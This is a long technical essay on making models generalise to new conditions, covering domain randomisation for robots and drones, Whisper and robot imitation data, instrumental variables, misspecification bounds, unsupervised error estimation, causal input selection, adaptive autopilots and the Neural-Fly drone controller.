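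Developers also have to decide how often to redraw the properties. They usually do it once per episode, and Muratore and colleagues explain why with the example of a stack of cubes. If the simulator changed the cubes' sizes at every step while they stayed in place, they would lose contact or overlap, and correcting this would make the stack move by itself. Developers must also judge how wide to make the ranges, since too little noise makes the randomisation pointless and too much makes the task impossible to learn. Good measurements allow narrow ranges. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on drone racing, used accurate models of the aircraft and varied mass by only 5% and thrust, drag and inertia by 10%, with delays of up to 40 milliseconds. The policies flew real drones without further training.

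### Ranges that widen during training

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) automated the choice of ranges over which simulated conditions varied. The team's earlier work with a simpler block had required a lot of manual tuning, going back and forth between the simulator and the real hand.

The automatic version starts with a single simulator, calibrated to the real hand. The program repeatedly picks one property at random, sets it to the upper or lower end of its current range, draws the others as usual and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. It moves the end outwards by a fixed step if the average is above a high threshold, and back if the average is below a low one. The policy therefore starts with an easy version of the task, and the ranges grow only as it learns to cope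 with them.

The resulting policy solved a Rubik's cube with a real five-fingered hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube. Even so, training ran continuously for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, while the team kept improving the simulator and the network. The training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

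Akkaya and colleagues combined training across many conditions with local fitting. They measured how the real fingers moved, corrected the simulator's model of the joints, and found that this improved performance significantly. This fitting, called system identification, set the starting point from which the ranges widened.

### Why memory matters

Randomised training requires one policy to cope with conditions that call for different actions. Suppose a robot has to push 100 pucks in turn to a line on the same table. Half of the simulated tables are slippery and need a gentle push, the other half are rough and need a hard one, and the wrong push always misses. A memoryless policy sees only the next puck and the line, which look the same on both kinds of table, so it hits the line 50 times on average, whatever it does. A policy that remembers the result of the first push can get the other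 99 right.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved a general version of this. They measure the loss from transfer as

Gap(π) = V* − V(π),

where V* is the highest expected reward that any policy could earn in the real world and V(π) is what the trained policy earns there. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same measure. Chen and colleagues assume M simulators, one of which matches the real world exactly, and a training process that finds the policy with the best average reward. For a task of H steps, the gap is then at most of the order of

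D · √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D limits how many steps, on average, it takes to get from any situation to any other. Leaving aside the logarithm, the total loss grows with the square root of H, so a task 100 times as long has one-tenth of the loss per step. Without memory, the total loss can stay proportional to H, as it does with the pucks. If any two simulators differ clearly in at least one situation, the bound is better still and grows only with a power of log H.

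For part of the proof, suppose some policy loses at most C in every simulator, for example by running a few tests and then acting on the results. The trained policy has the best average reward, so its losses also average at most C, and over M simulators they add up to at most MC. No loss can be negative, so the loss in any one simulator, including the one that matches the real world, is at most MC.

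The assumptions limit what this proves. Real training doesn't find the best possible policy, and no simulator matches the world exactly. The limit D also excludes irreversible mistakes, such as a drone crashing while it tests its motors, which leaves it unable to use what it learned. When the properties vary continuously, the theory requires that a reasonable share of the simulators behave much like the real world, and the bound gets worse as that share shrinks. Very wide ranges are more likely to include the place of use, but they make simulators close to it rarer in training.

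The experiments only partly support the idea that memory helps. Peng and colleagues' 89% was achieved with a recurrent policy, meaning one that carried a running summary of earlier steps. The memoryless network with the same randomisation reached 67%, and a third network, which received the last eight states and actions as extra inputs, reached 70%. But the memoryless network had only 12 real trials, and the difference between roughly 25 successes in 28 trials and 8 in 12 could well be chance.

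A later experiment found no clear benefit from memory. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained a network to race drones and tried adding its recent actions or states to its inputs. Neither clearly improved its reward in simulation, and neither did adding the drone's true physical properties, which a memory is supposed to help the network infer. Ferede and colleagues suggest that longer training or different settings might change the result. Another possibility is that the network didn't need the information, because it observed the drone's speed, rotation and propeller speeds afresh at each step and could correct many errors as they appeared. With the pucks, by contrast, nothing in the current view shows which push is right.

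### Variety in real data

Perhaps the best-known success on real data is in speech recognition. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained the Whisper model on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet and tested it without fine-tuning (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). On LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobooks, it got 2.7% of words wrong, the same as a strong model trained on LibriSpeech itself. On other English recordings, including phone calls and meetings, Whisper got an average of 12.8% of words wrong, compared with 29.3% for the LibriSpeech model. By 2025, newer models also trained on large mixed collections had overtaken Whisper on public English leaderboards.

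Whisper was trained on far more transcribed audio than its rival, and the audio was also more varied, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from variety. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) separates the effect of variety from that of quantity. The researchers recorded people using a hand-held gripper to do simple jobs, such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug or placing a computer mouse on its mat. They recorded each job in 32 places, with a different object in each, and trained robots to imitate the recordings from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 places. They tested the robots in eight new places with new objects. To reduce bias, they compared several policies at once, choosing at random which one ran next from the same starting position.

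If S is the score, with a maximum of 1, and X is the number of training places, the results roughly followed a power law,

1 − S = β · X^α,

with α negative. More recordings from the same places helped at first and then stopped helping. With 32 places, the gains levelled off at about 1,600 recordings, or 50 per place. In a related test in which only the place changed, more places improved the results even when the total number of recordings stayed the same. The researchers therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible and using one object in each.

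They tried this recipe on two new jobs, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and in new places the robots succeeded in 87.5% of trials for towels and 90% for the charger. The success rates for the original jobs were 85% for pouring water and 92.5% for placing the mouse. This is strong evidence for the general approach, because the robots had no training in the test places. But success rates varied a good deal between places, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for pouring water.

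The power law also implies that a near-perfect score would require training in far more places. The score for placing the mouse was 0.933 with 32 places, and the researchers predict that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191. At that rate, the shortfall from a perfect score would roughly halve each time the number of places quadrupled. The prediction is a long extrapolation from six data points per curve, and nobody had tested it when the paper was published.

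The robots also depended on pictures from outside the study, which covered many more scenes than the researchers' own recordings. The part of the network that processes images had already been trained on a large collection of these pictures, and the researchers fine-tuned it on their recordings. When they trained that part from scratch instead, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Recordings from thirty-two places were enough to adapt the pretrained network, but far too few to train it from scratch.

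### What generality costs

The drone experiment shows how much performance a general model loses. Ferede and colleagues trained one network to fly both a 3-inch and a 5-inch racing drone, drawing the simulated drone's properties from ranges wide enough to include both. The two drones handle very differently, and the smaller one has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger. For comparison, the group trained separate networks around each drone's measured properties, with between 0% and 30% random variation. Each network then made three real 12-second flights around a course of gates.

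| Network | Gates passed, 3-inch drone | Gates passed, 5-inch drone |
|---|---|---|
| One network for both drones | 31 | 46 |
| Tuned to the drone, 30% variation | 37 | 41–42 |
| Tuned to the drone, 20% variation | 35–36 | 48–49 |
| Tuned to the drone, 10% variation | 38–39 | 46–47 |
| Tuned to the drone, no variation | 5–7 | 8–13 |

The general network passed about 20% fewer gates than the best tuned network on the small drone, but only about 5% fewer on the large one. In simulation, the tuned networks crashed in at least 99.8% of runs on the drone they weren't tuned for, while the general network crashed in 5.4% of runs on the small drone and 1.2% on the large one. Tuning therefore makes sense for someone who has one drone and can measure it, though someone with a mixed fleet might accept passing fewer gates in order to use one network. But the group chose the training ranges to include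 both of these drones, so the experiment does not show how the general network would fly a third.

The bottom row shows the risk of fitting the simulator too closely. The networks trained with no variation were the best or nearly the best in simulation, but they could barely get round the course in reality. Local fitting worked only with some randomisation added to cover the errors in the measurements.

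Too much randomisation makes a policy cautious, because it has to use actions that are tolerable under every set of properties it might face. The large drone's average speed fell from about 8.7 metres per second with 10% variation to 7.0 with 30%. Training for the worst case will probably make this problem worse, since a car scored in training only on the iciest road will also drive slowly on a dry one.

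A broader comparison found that robust training usually helps, but less when conditions change a lot. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib* (a different group from the one that proved the theorem), compared 14 robust methods with six standard ones under 220 changed conditions. The methods included domain randomisation, training against an adversary, and worst-case objectives of the form

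maximise over π the lowest value of J(π; P) for any P in a set 𝒫,

where P describes how the world responds to actions. This resembles group DRO, with a set of possible worlds in place of the training groups. On a scale with 0 and 100 fixed at reference scores for each task, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

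The best method depended on what changed. When one thing changed at a time, a version of domain randomisation did best with altered physics and with delays. A method that trains against an adversary corrupting the robot's observations did best with observation errors, and also with errors in carrying out actions, which it was not designed for. *RobustRLlib* concluded that a method's stated purpose is an unreliable guide to its strengths. Combined changes lowered scores more than any single change. The paper tested two of the strongest methods on combined changes, neither of them domain randomisation, and both fell below half their normal scores.

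A general policy can also do its task well but unsafely. In simulated tests of a robot arm opening a drawer, a policy trained with domain randomisation performed as well as the best safety-oriented method, which scored 99.6%. But it exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode, while the safety-oriented policy stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes. Varying the physics in training doesn't protect the joints unless the training also penalises strain.

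Finally, randomisation can slow learning, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDEA*. They add that policies which infer their conditions from history can be slow to respond. Their method still trains a policy across many obstacle layouts, but the policy issues only a few high-level commands. A feedback controller on each vehicle adjusts the motors until the movement matches the command, so the policy need not learn about friction. They report that in real tests with two vehicles on four navigation tasks, the method's success rates were more than 20% higher than those of the comparison methods, which included domain randomisation.

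## The case for writing part of the model by hand

A developer may have no data from the place of use or similar places, but still know something that holds there, such as a law of physics or the fact that a coin toss was unrelated to how ill a patient was. Writing part of the model by hand means building in this knowledge and learning the rest from data.

Amodei and colleagues doubted in 2016 that any family of models is wide enough to contain the truth. Even if a family contained every computer program, finite data could identify only programs up to a certain length, and the shortest program that describes nature may be longer. They suggested making only assumptions one can defend.

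Writing part of the model by hand changes the contract the developer can offer. In software engineering, a contract states what a component will do if its inputs meet certain conditions. A partially specified model requires the data in training and in use to match only in the features it assumes. This condition is weaker than requiring identical distributions, and someone who knows the new hospital has a better chance of judging whether it holds there.

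### What a linear assumption buys

With one input, the linear regression that Amodei and colleagues used as their example is y = wx + v, where the noise v averages zero for every value of x. Multiplying both sides by x and averaging gives

E[xy] = w E[x²] + E[xv].

The last term is zero because v averages zero whatever x is, so w = E[xy]/E[x²]. The derivation does not use the shape of the noise.

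Suppose the true w is 3, and x is 1 or 2 equally often. When x is 1, the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. When x is 2, the noise is larger and lopsided, at +6 a quarter of the time and −2 otherwise. Then E[xy] is 7.5 and E[x²] is 2.5, so the formula gives 3. At a new place where x is 2 in 90% of cases, the averages are 11.1 and 3.7, and the formula gives 3 again.

This weight also gives the lowest squared error in both places. With any other weight w′, the average squared error is

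(w − w′)² E[x²] + E[v²].

The second term does not depend on w′, and the first is zero only when w′ = w. Changing the inputs can therefore alter the size of the error but not the best weight.

A simulation in *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference* (2024) shows the advantage of knowing the right form. The true relation was linear, and in the test data the average of two inputs rose from 1 to 3 and their spread increased. Linear regression still passed the paper's statistical test of generalisation, while the results of two more flexible methods got worse, probably because they had overfitted the training data.

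The argument fails if the true relation is not linear. Suppose that y = x² exactly and the training inputs are again 1 and 2 in equal numbers. The formula gives w = 4.5/2.5 = 1.8. With 90% of cases at x = 2, it gives about 1.97, so the best weight now depends on how often each input occurs. With w = 1.8, the model predicts 7.2 at x = 4, where the correct answer is 16. This mistake would be detectable in the training data, because the errors average −0.8 at x = 1 and +0.4 at x = 2 instead of zero. But if the relation were linear up to x = 2 and curved beyond it, the training data would not show the curve.

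### Moment conditions and instruments

The equation behind the linear example, E[x(y − wx)] = 0, is a moment condition, a statement that some average is zero when the parameters have their true values. The economist Lars Peter Hansen developed a general theory for such conditions in 1982, the generalised method of moments (GMM). The analyst writes down a function g for which

E[g(data, β)] = 0

at the true β, replaces the expectation with an average over the sample, and looks for the β that brings it closest to zero. If there are more conditions than unknowns, no β will usually satisfy them all exactly, so the analyst minimises a weighted sum of their squares. If the minimum is still too far from zero to be due to chance, at least one of the conditions is false. The extra conditions therefore provide a partial check on the assumptions.

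Instrumental variables often supply moment conditions. Suppose each unit of a drug shortens a hospital stay by two days, and severe illness lengthens it by six days. Doctors give sicker patients more of the drug, but the records do not include severity. The hospital tosses a coin for each patient to decide whether the doctor gets a reminder about the drug, and a reminder raises the dose by one unit. The four combinations of severity (severe or not) and reminder (sent or not) are equally common.

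| Reminder | Illness (not recorded) | Dose | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Mild | 1 | 10 |
| No | Severe | 3 | 12 |
| Yes | Mild | 2 | 8 |
| Yes | Severe | 4 | 10 |

Ordinary regression of the stay on the dose gives a slope of +0.4, as if the drug lengthened stays. The reminder is the instrument: it changes the dose but is unrelated to severity, because it was assigned by coin flip. Patients with a reminder received 3 units on average and stayed 9 days, while the others received 2 units and stayed 11. The estimated effect is therefore (9 − 11)/(3 − 2) = −2 days per unit, which is correct. The analyst did not have to model how severity affects the stay or how doctors choose doses.

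While doctors keep their habits, the slope of +0.4 helps predict who will stay longer, because a high dose is a sign of severe illness. At a hospital where doctors ignore severity when they set the dose, the slope would be −2. Amodei and colleagues see distribution shift as a kind of counterfactual question about what would happen if the world were different in some respect. Instruments help answer such questions if the drug works the same way in both hospitals.

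### When the written part may be wrong

The reminder might also prompt doctors to send patients home earlier, whatever the dose. Armstrong (2025), in *Misspecification in Econometrics*, reviews ways of dealing with such doubts. Most of them widen the doubtful model until the analyst can defend it, and then judge each estimator by how it performs in the wider model. For an instrument z, the wider model is

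y = βx + γz + u,

where γ is the direct effect of the instrument and u is everything unrecorded. The original model assumed that γ is zero. If γ can be anything, the data are compatible with any value of β, so the analyst has to set a limit.

Suppose doctors agree that the reminder could not change the stay directly by more than half a day. The difference between the groups, −2 days, equals β + γ, so β lies between −2.5 and −1.5, and the drug still clearly helps. A small error in the assumption does much more damage when the instrument is weak. If the reminder had raised the dose by only 0.2 units, the difference would have been −0.4 days, and the same half-day uncertainty would put β anywhere between −4.5 and +0.5.

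The same remedy works for the straight line. In 1978, Sacks and Ylvisaker proposed adding an unknown error r(x) of limited size to a linear model. Suppose an engineer knows the height and slope of a curve at x = 1.5 and knows that its second derivative never exceeds 2 in size. By Taylor's theorem, the tangent at 1.5 is then wrong by at most (x − 1.5)². For the curve y = x², the tangent predicts 9.75 at x = 4, with a possible error of 6.25 either way. The true value, 16, is at the top of that range. At x = 2 the possible error is only 0.25, so the engineer can use the limit to tell where the model is still useful.

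An analyst can sometimes drop an assumption entirely and still learn something. Suppose a hospital knows the outcome for 80% of its patients, and 10% of those had sepsis. Without assuming that the other patients were similar, the analyst can still conclude that the overall rate is between 8%, if none of the others had sepsis, and 28%, if all of them did. Charles Manski developed this kind of analysis, and Armstrong treats it as another way of widening a model.

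These methods give less precise answers, and someone still has to choose the limit. Armstrong stresses that different ways of widening a model can lead to different conclusions. But doctors may find it easier to agree that a direct effect is under half a day than that it is exactly zero.

### Estimating error without answers

A hospital may not need a model that works everywhere if it can tell when the model is failing. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) shows how to estimate a model's error from unlabelled data, even when that data is very different from the training data.

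Estimating a model's error rate in a new hospital from patient records without diagnoses requires some assumption. Two hospitals could have identical records, even if each record belongs to a patient with sepsis in one and a healthy patient in the other. A model that is wrong about 10% of patients in the first hospital would then be wrong about 90% in the second. Any method that uses only the records must return the same estimate for both, so its estimate will be off by at least 40 percentage points in at least one of them.

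Steinhardt and Liang assume that the input divides into three parts, or views, that are independent once the answer is given. The simplest version of the idea, which Dawid and Skene formalised in 1979, compares three classifiers. Suppose three sepsis alarms use different measurements, and each is equally accurate on septic and healthy patients. Among patients with the same true answer, a mistake by one alarm says nothing about whether another is wrong. If alarm i has accuracy a_i, let c_i = 2a_i − 1. The rate at which alarms i and j agree, A_ij, then satisfies

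2A_ij − 1 = c_i c_j.

Suppose alarms 1 and 2 agree on 74% of patients, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so c_1² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. This gives c_1 = 0.8 and an accuracy of 90% for the first alarm. The same method gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third, without using any patient's diagnosis. Two alarms would not be enough, because they provide one equation for two unknowns.

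The equations have a second solution, in which the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Alarms that are usually wrong can agree as often as alarms that are usually right, so the analyst has to assume that the model tends to be right. Shared faults are a more likely problem. If alarms 1 and 2 both rely on the same faulty thermometer, they might agree on 82% of patients with no change in their accuracy. The calculation would then give alarm 1 an accuracy of about 96%.

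Steinhardt and Liang extended the method from right and wrong answers to graded scores, including the log loss that developers use to train many classifiers. The number of unlabelled examples it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes, but not with the number of inputs. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, then tested the method on images dimmed by increasing amounts. It estimated the classifier's error accurately at every level of dimming. When they used the same equations to retrain the classifier without new labels, it did worse than the original on slightly dimmed images, but far better on heavily dimmed ones.

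The test was favourable because Steinhardt and Liang had built each image from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, to make sure that the views were independent. The parts of an ordinary photograph are not, and they call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. One of their extensions allows for subclasses, such as different ways of writing a 4, but they left open how much dependence the method could tolerate in general.

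Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an independence assumption is false, but never that the covariate shift assumption is. With four alarms, independence implies that c_1c_2 × c_3c_4 = c_1c_3 × c_2c_4, and a hospital can check this equation using only the agreement rates.

Later researchers found a simpler pattern, called accuracy on the line. Across many models, accuracy on new data often rises in step with accuracy on the old data, so one might use accuracy on the old data to predict accuracy on the new. But the correlation holds only when most of the shift is in the inputs, according to *Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025), the slides from a Columbia lecture. It breaks down when the relation between input and outcome changes a lot, which is when a hospital most needs a warning.

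### Written physics with a learned remainder

Physical laws are the most dependable things to write by hand, because they are the same in every place of use. A common design combines the known equations with a network trained to predict what they leave out. Neural-Fly, a drone controller, supplements such equations with a part that keeps adapting in flight.

NeuralGCM, a weather and climate model that Google researchers and their collaborators published in 2024, applies this design to the whole atmosphere. Written equations calculate how air moves between large grid cells, and a neural network handles processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation. The developers trained the combination on past weather, and it can simulate decades of climate. But they reported that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The equations of motion still hold in a warmer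 world, but the network would face conditions that were not in its training data.

Beucler and colleagues addressed this problem in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2024) by rewriting the network's inputs. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so after four degrees, air at 80% relative humidity contains about 31% more vapour than before. That may be outside the range of the training data. A network that receives relative humidity instead of the amount of vapour still gets 80%, which is within that range, and the relationship between relative humidity and clouds changes less as the climate warms. With inputs of this kind, the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of climates in three atmospheric models. However, these tests were offline, so the networks' errors could not feed back into a running simulation and build up.

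### Choosing inputs by cause

When no physical law is available, developers can try to choose stable inputs by asking what causes the outcome. If sun exposure causes skin cancer by the same biological process everywhere, its relation to the disease should hold in other countries. A symptom may be less reliable. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin-cancer symptom that depends on skin tone and so may mislead a model in a different population.

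In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an object's shape determined its class. Its colour agreed with the class 98% of the time in the training data but only 2% of the time in the test data. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from nearly 99% in training to 14% in the test, while a classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% in both.

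Medical researchers disagree about how strictly to limit the variables a model uses. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes one method that allows only the direct causes of the outcome and another that allows the Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes all the others redundant for prediction. The Markov blanket normally includes effects of the outcome, such as symptoms, as well as its causes.

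Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 real prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several domains, so they could train models in some and test them in others. For every task, they made a short list of inputs that almost certainly affect the outcome and are not affected by it. A longer list added arguable causes. For diabetes, the short list contained education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The longer one added inputs such as obesity and diet, which can also change because of diabetes. Neither list included high blood pressure, because they classed it as an effect of the disease.

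In all 16 tasks, models that used every available input were the most accurate in new domains, within the margin of error. Models trained on the longer lists also did better than those trained on the short ones. In seven tasks, models restricted to the short list did little more than predict the more common answer. In five tasks, the data included clear effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy in new domains every time. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods, which try to find stable relations automatically, did no better than ordinary models trained on the longer lists.

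These results are consistent with the theory, which guarantees the smallest error in the worst case, when everything except the mechanism behind the outcome may change by any amount. Real domains often differ less than that, so a symptom can still help predict the outcome even if the relationship between them has shifted a little. The short lists also contained very few inputs, only 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital, but the longer list for that task had 1,445 and did not beat the full set either.

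Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the supposed causes were not stable. In the income prediction task, race and place of birth were on the causal list, yet their relation to income changed a great deal between domains. For many inputs not on the list, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues concluded that Nastl and Hardt had either misclassified some inputs or missed hidden variables that influenced the outcome. In their own simulation, the model restricted to the cause did worse when the other relations held, but better when they reversed sign.

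Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, blame hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome and whose distribution differs between domains. An input that doesn't cause the outcome can then improve predictions by standing in for the hidden variable. In their comparison, boosted decision trees were 69.9% accurate in new domains when they used only causes as inputs, 76.7% with arguable causes and 77.0% with all inputs. The abstract of a related paper, *When Shift Happens* (2025), reports a proof that good generalisation under such shifts requires relations specific to each environment, which is an argument for local fitting.

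The replies explain the result well, but they do not make the method practical for everyday use. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and checked that moving any single input on or off a list made little difference. If their lists were still wrong, most developers' lists will be wrong too. Nastl and Hardt accept that causal methods may help in other cases, such as predicting deaths from pneumonia, where the treatment given to asthmatic patients led to errors in earlier models.

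Kostin and colleagues propose a more modest use for causal knowledge. The expert supplies several candidate sets of inputs, and a few labelled local cases help choose between them. The procedure trains one linear model per set on the large source dataset and another on the local cases alone. It discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from those of the local model, and if none remain, it returns the local model. Otherwise it combines the remaining candidates, drops those that are far from the combination, and repeats.

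A few local cases are provably enough to match the best candidate model if the candidates differ enough in accuracy at the place of use, and if the source data are plentiful and cover similar inputs. When the differences are too small for the number of local cases, no procedure can reliably pick the best candidate. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the shift between the source data and the place of use is large, since bad candidates are then easy to spot.

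### Has it scaled, and what does it cost?

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wondered whether partially specified models would only suit simple situations or give cautious predictions. A decade later, the best evidence that they can do more comes from physics, since the atmosphere is complex. Written equations can supply much of the model there because scientists have tested them for a long time. The approach has much less evidence behind it for hospital records or household surveys, where the relations depend on human institutions. Steinhardt and Liang's test used images made to fit the assumption, and the causal lists did not help on real tables. Armstrong's wider models can be defended in such settings, but they often give the cautious answers that worried Amodei and colleagues.

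The approach also takes a lot of expert time. The Columbia lecture describes the knowledge needed to choose good assumptions as "institutional knowledge" and notes that machine-learning researchers have long neglected it. In one of its examples, a model predicts income in California and then in Puerto Rico. The relation between the inputs and income changed most in occupations that rely on language, because the official languages differ. A developer could write this into a model in an afternoon, but somebody would have to notice it first.

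A wrong assumption does more lasting damage than a shortage of data, because more data doesn't correct it. In the example where y = x², more training cases at x = 1 and x = 2 would only narrow the confidence interval around a weight of 1.8, but a place where x is always 4 needs a weight of 4.

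## The case for leaving part of the model to be learned in use

Some facts about a place of use do not exist until the system is working there. The designers of a delivery drone cannot know in advance how hard the wind will blow in a particular street during a flight, and the wind changes within minutes. A model fitted to local conditions would be out of date by the time it was ready, and a drone using a general model would have to fly in a way that is tolerable in any wind. The designers can instead fix the parts of the model that stay the same, such as the laws of motion and the way air flows around this drone, and let the drone estimate the effect of the wind as it flies.

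The argument also applies to facts that engineers could measure in advance, but not well enough. Muratore and colleagues point out that even a simulator with very accurate parameters is still an approximation. Simulators often underestimate friction, for example, so a robot trained in one may push too gently to get moving. If the robot pushes harder whenever it fails to move, its designers don't need the right value for friction.

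Systems that learn in use differ in what changes and what signal drives the change. In the table, "weights" means the parameters of a neural network.

| What changes | Signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few parameters | Measurements of the thing the model predicts | A drone estimates the force of the wind |
| Memory or context, with frozen weights | Recent observations, or text in the input | A language model follows a correction from earlier in a conversation |
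| Weights, without correct answers (test-time training) | A task that the input itself supplies, such as predicting its hidden parts | An image classifier adjusts to a new camera |
| Weights, from outcomes | Later results, or users' reactions | A code editor learns which suggestions programmers accept |

Changing more of the model allows larger corrections, but it also makes the system's future behaviour harder to predict.

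### Adaptive control and how it fails

Engineers have built machines that adjust a few of their own parameters since the 1950s. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the original demand to autopilots. A fast aircraft flies at such different speeds and altitudes that any fixed setting suits only some of them. In 1958, researchers proposed what became known as the MIT rule,

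dθ/dt = −k · e · (de/dθ),

where θ is the adjustable parameter, e is the difference between what the aircraft does and what it should do, and k sets the speed of learning. The rule always moves θ in the direction that reduces the squared error.

Suppose the pilot asks for a turn of 1 degree per second. The autopilot multiplies the command by θ, and the aircraft turns at bθ degrees per second, where b depends on speed and altitude and is unknown. If b is 2, θ should be 0.5. It starts at 1, so the aircraft turns twice as fast as it should and the error e is 1. At each step, the autopilot subtracts a quarter of the error from θ. The derivative de/dθ is b, a positive constant, so the step size can absorb it. θ then goes to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and the error halves each time without the autopilot ever estimating b.

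With a step size of 0.625 instead of 0.25, the error shrinks even faster, from 1 to −0.25 to 0.06. But if every measurement arrives one step late, the errors are 1, −0.25, −1.5, −1.19, 0.69 and 2.17. The swings keep growing because each correction is based on an out-of-date measurement of the aircraft. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the MIT rule can become unstable in this way. From the 1960s, researchers replaced it with rules that were proved stable. The usual proof shows that the rule can never increase a certain quantity, similar to the energy of a pendulum.

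These proofs assumed that the equations had the right form and only their parameters were unknown. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, studied what happens when the real machine has fast vibrations that the equations leave out, or unmeasurable disturbances. They showed that parts of the error equations have infinite gain, which means a limited input can produce an unlimited response. The result was controversial, and when a journal published the 1985 version, an editor's note described years of discussion among specialists and pointed readers to a commentary at the end.

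*Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984) distinguishes five ways in which such systems become unstable. One of them, parameter drift, is easy to see in the autopilot example. Suppose the aircraft is flying almost straight, with a command of 0.01 degrees per second, and a faulty sensor reads 0.05 too low. The measured error is then

e = 0.01(2θ − 1) − 0.05,

which is zero when θ is 3. The autopilot therefore slowly raises θ from 0.5 to 3. Nobody notices, because the aircraft is still turning at only 0.06 degrees per second. But when the pilot next asks for 1 degree per second, it turns at 6. If the pilot had been asking for 1 degree per second all along, the same faulty sensor would have moved θ only to 0.525.

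An adaptive system needs varied experience to learn the right values, and safe operation may not provide it. A controller has to probe the machine to learn about it, but also has to act cautiously to keep the machine stable. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Alexander Feldbaum with describing this conflict in 1960.

Designers have two simple remedies for drift. They can limit the parameter. If θ must stay between 0.25 and 1, the aircraft can never turn at more than twice the commanded rate while b is 2. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, used such limits to make linear systems robust to unmodelled vibrations when every relevant quantity can be measured. Designers can also constantly pull the parameter back towards a safe value. During straight flight the measurements contain little information, so the pull dominates and θ stays near 0.5.

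The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened on 15 November 1967. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA paper, describes the loss of X-15-3, the only one of the agency's X-15 rocket planes with an adaptive flight control system. It went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, was killed. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used a detailed model of the controller to simulate the circumstances behind the aircraft's abnormal behaviour. They then designed a new controller using theory developed since the accident. The simulation supports a link between the accident and the adaptive system, but it does not rule out other contributing causes.

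### Neural-Fly: written physics, learned features and a few live coefficients

Neural-Fly, a drone controller, combines all four approaches. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, began with the equations of motion, which they wrote by hand:

mass × acceleration = gravity + thrust + f.

The remainder, f, is the force of the air on the drone. It depends on the drone's own movement, x, and on the wind, w. They approximate it as

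f(x, w) ≈ φ(x) · a(w),

where φ is a set of features that are the same in every wind and a is a list of coefficients that depend on the wind.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the drag on a drone is the square of its speed through the air. If it flies at speed v into a headwind w, the drag is

(v + w)² = v² + 2wv + w².

The features v², v and 1 never change, and the wind affects only their coefficients, which are 1, 2w and w². A drone that already has the features can adapt to a new wind by estimating three numbers. The air around a real drone is more complicated, so O'Connell and colleagues used a neural network to learn the features, with 12 coefficients.

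They trained the network on 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. At each training step, the program picked one of the winds and drew two separate batches of data from it. It calculated the best coefficients for one batch, then adjusted the network so that those coefficients also predicted the forces in the other. This prepares the network for flight, where the drone estimates coefficients from recent data and uses them a moment later.

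A drone leans into the wind, so the network could have taken a shortcut by inferring the wind from the drone's angle and building it into the features. Such features might fail in a new wind. The group therefore trained a second network to predict the wind from the features, and penalised the first network when the predictions were accurate. This method has much the same aim as invariant risk minimisation.

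In flight, the feature network is frozen and only the coefficients change. The drone calculates y, a noisy measurement of the air's force, by subtracting the known forces from those implied by its acceleration. It then updates its estimate â of the coefficients by the rule

dâ/dt = −λâ − Pφᵀ R⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀ s.

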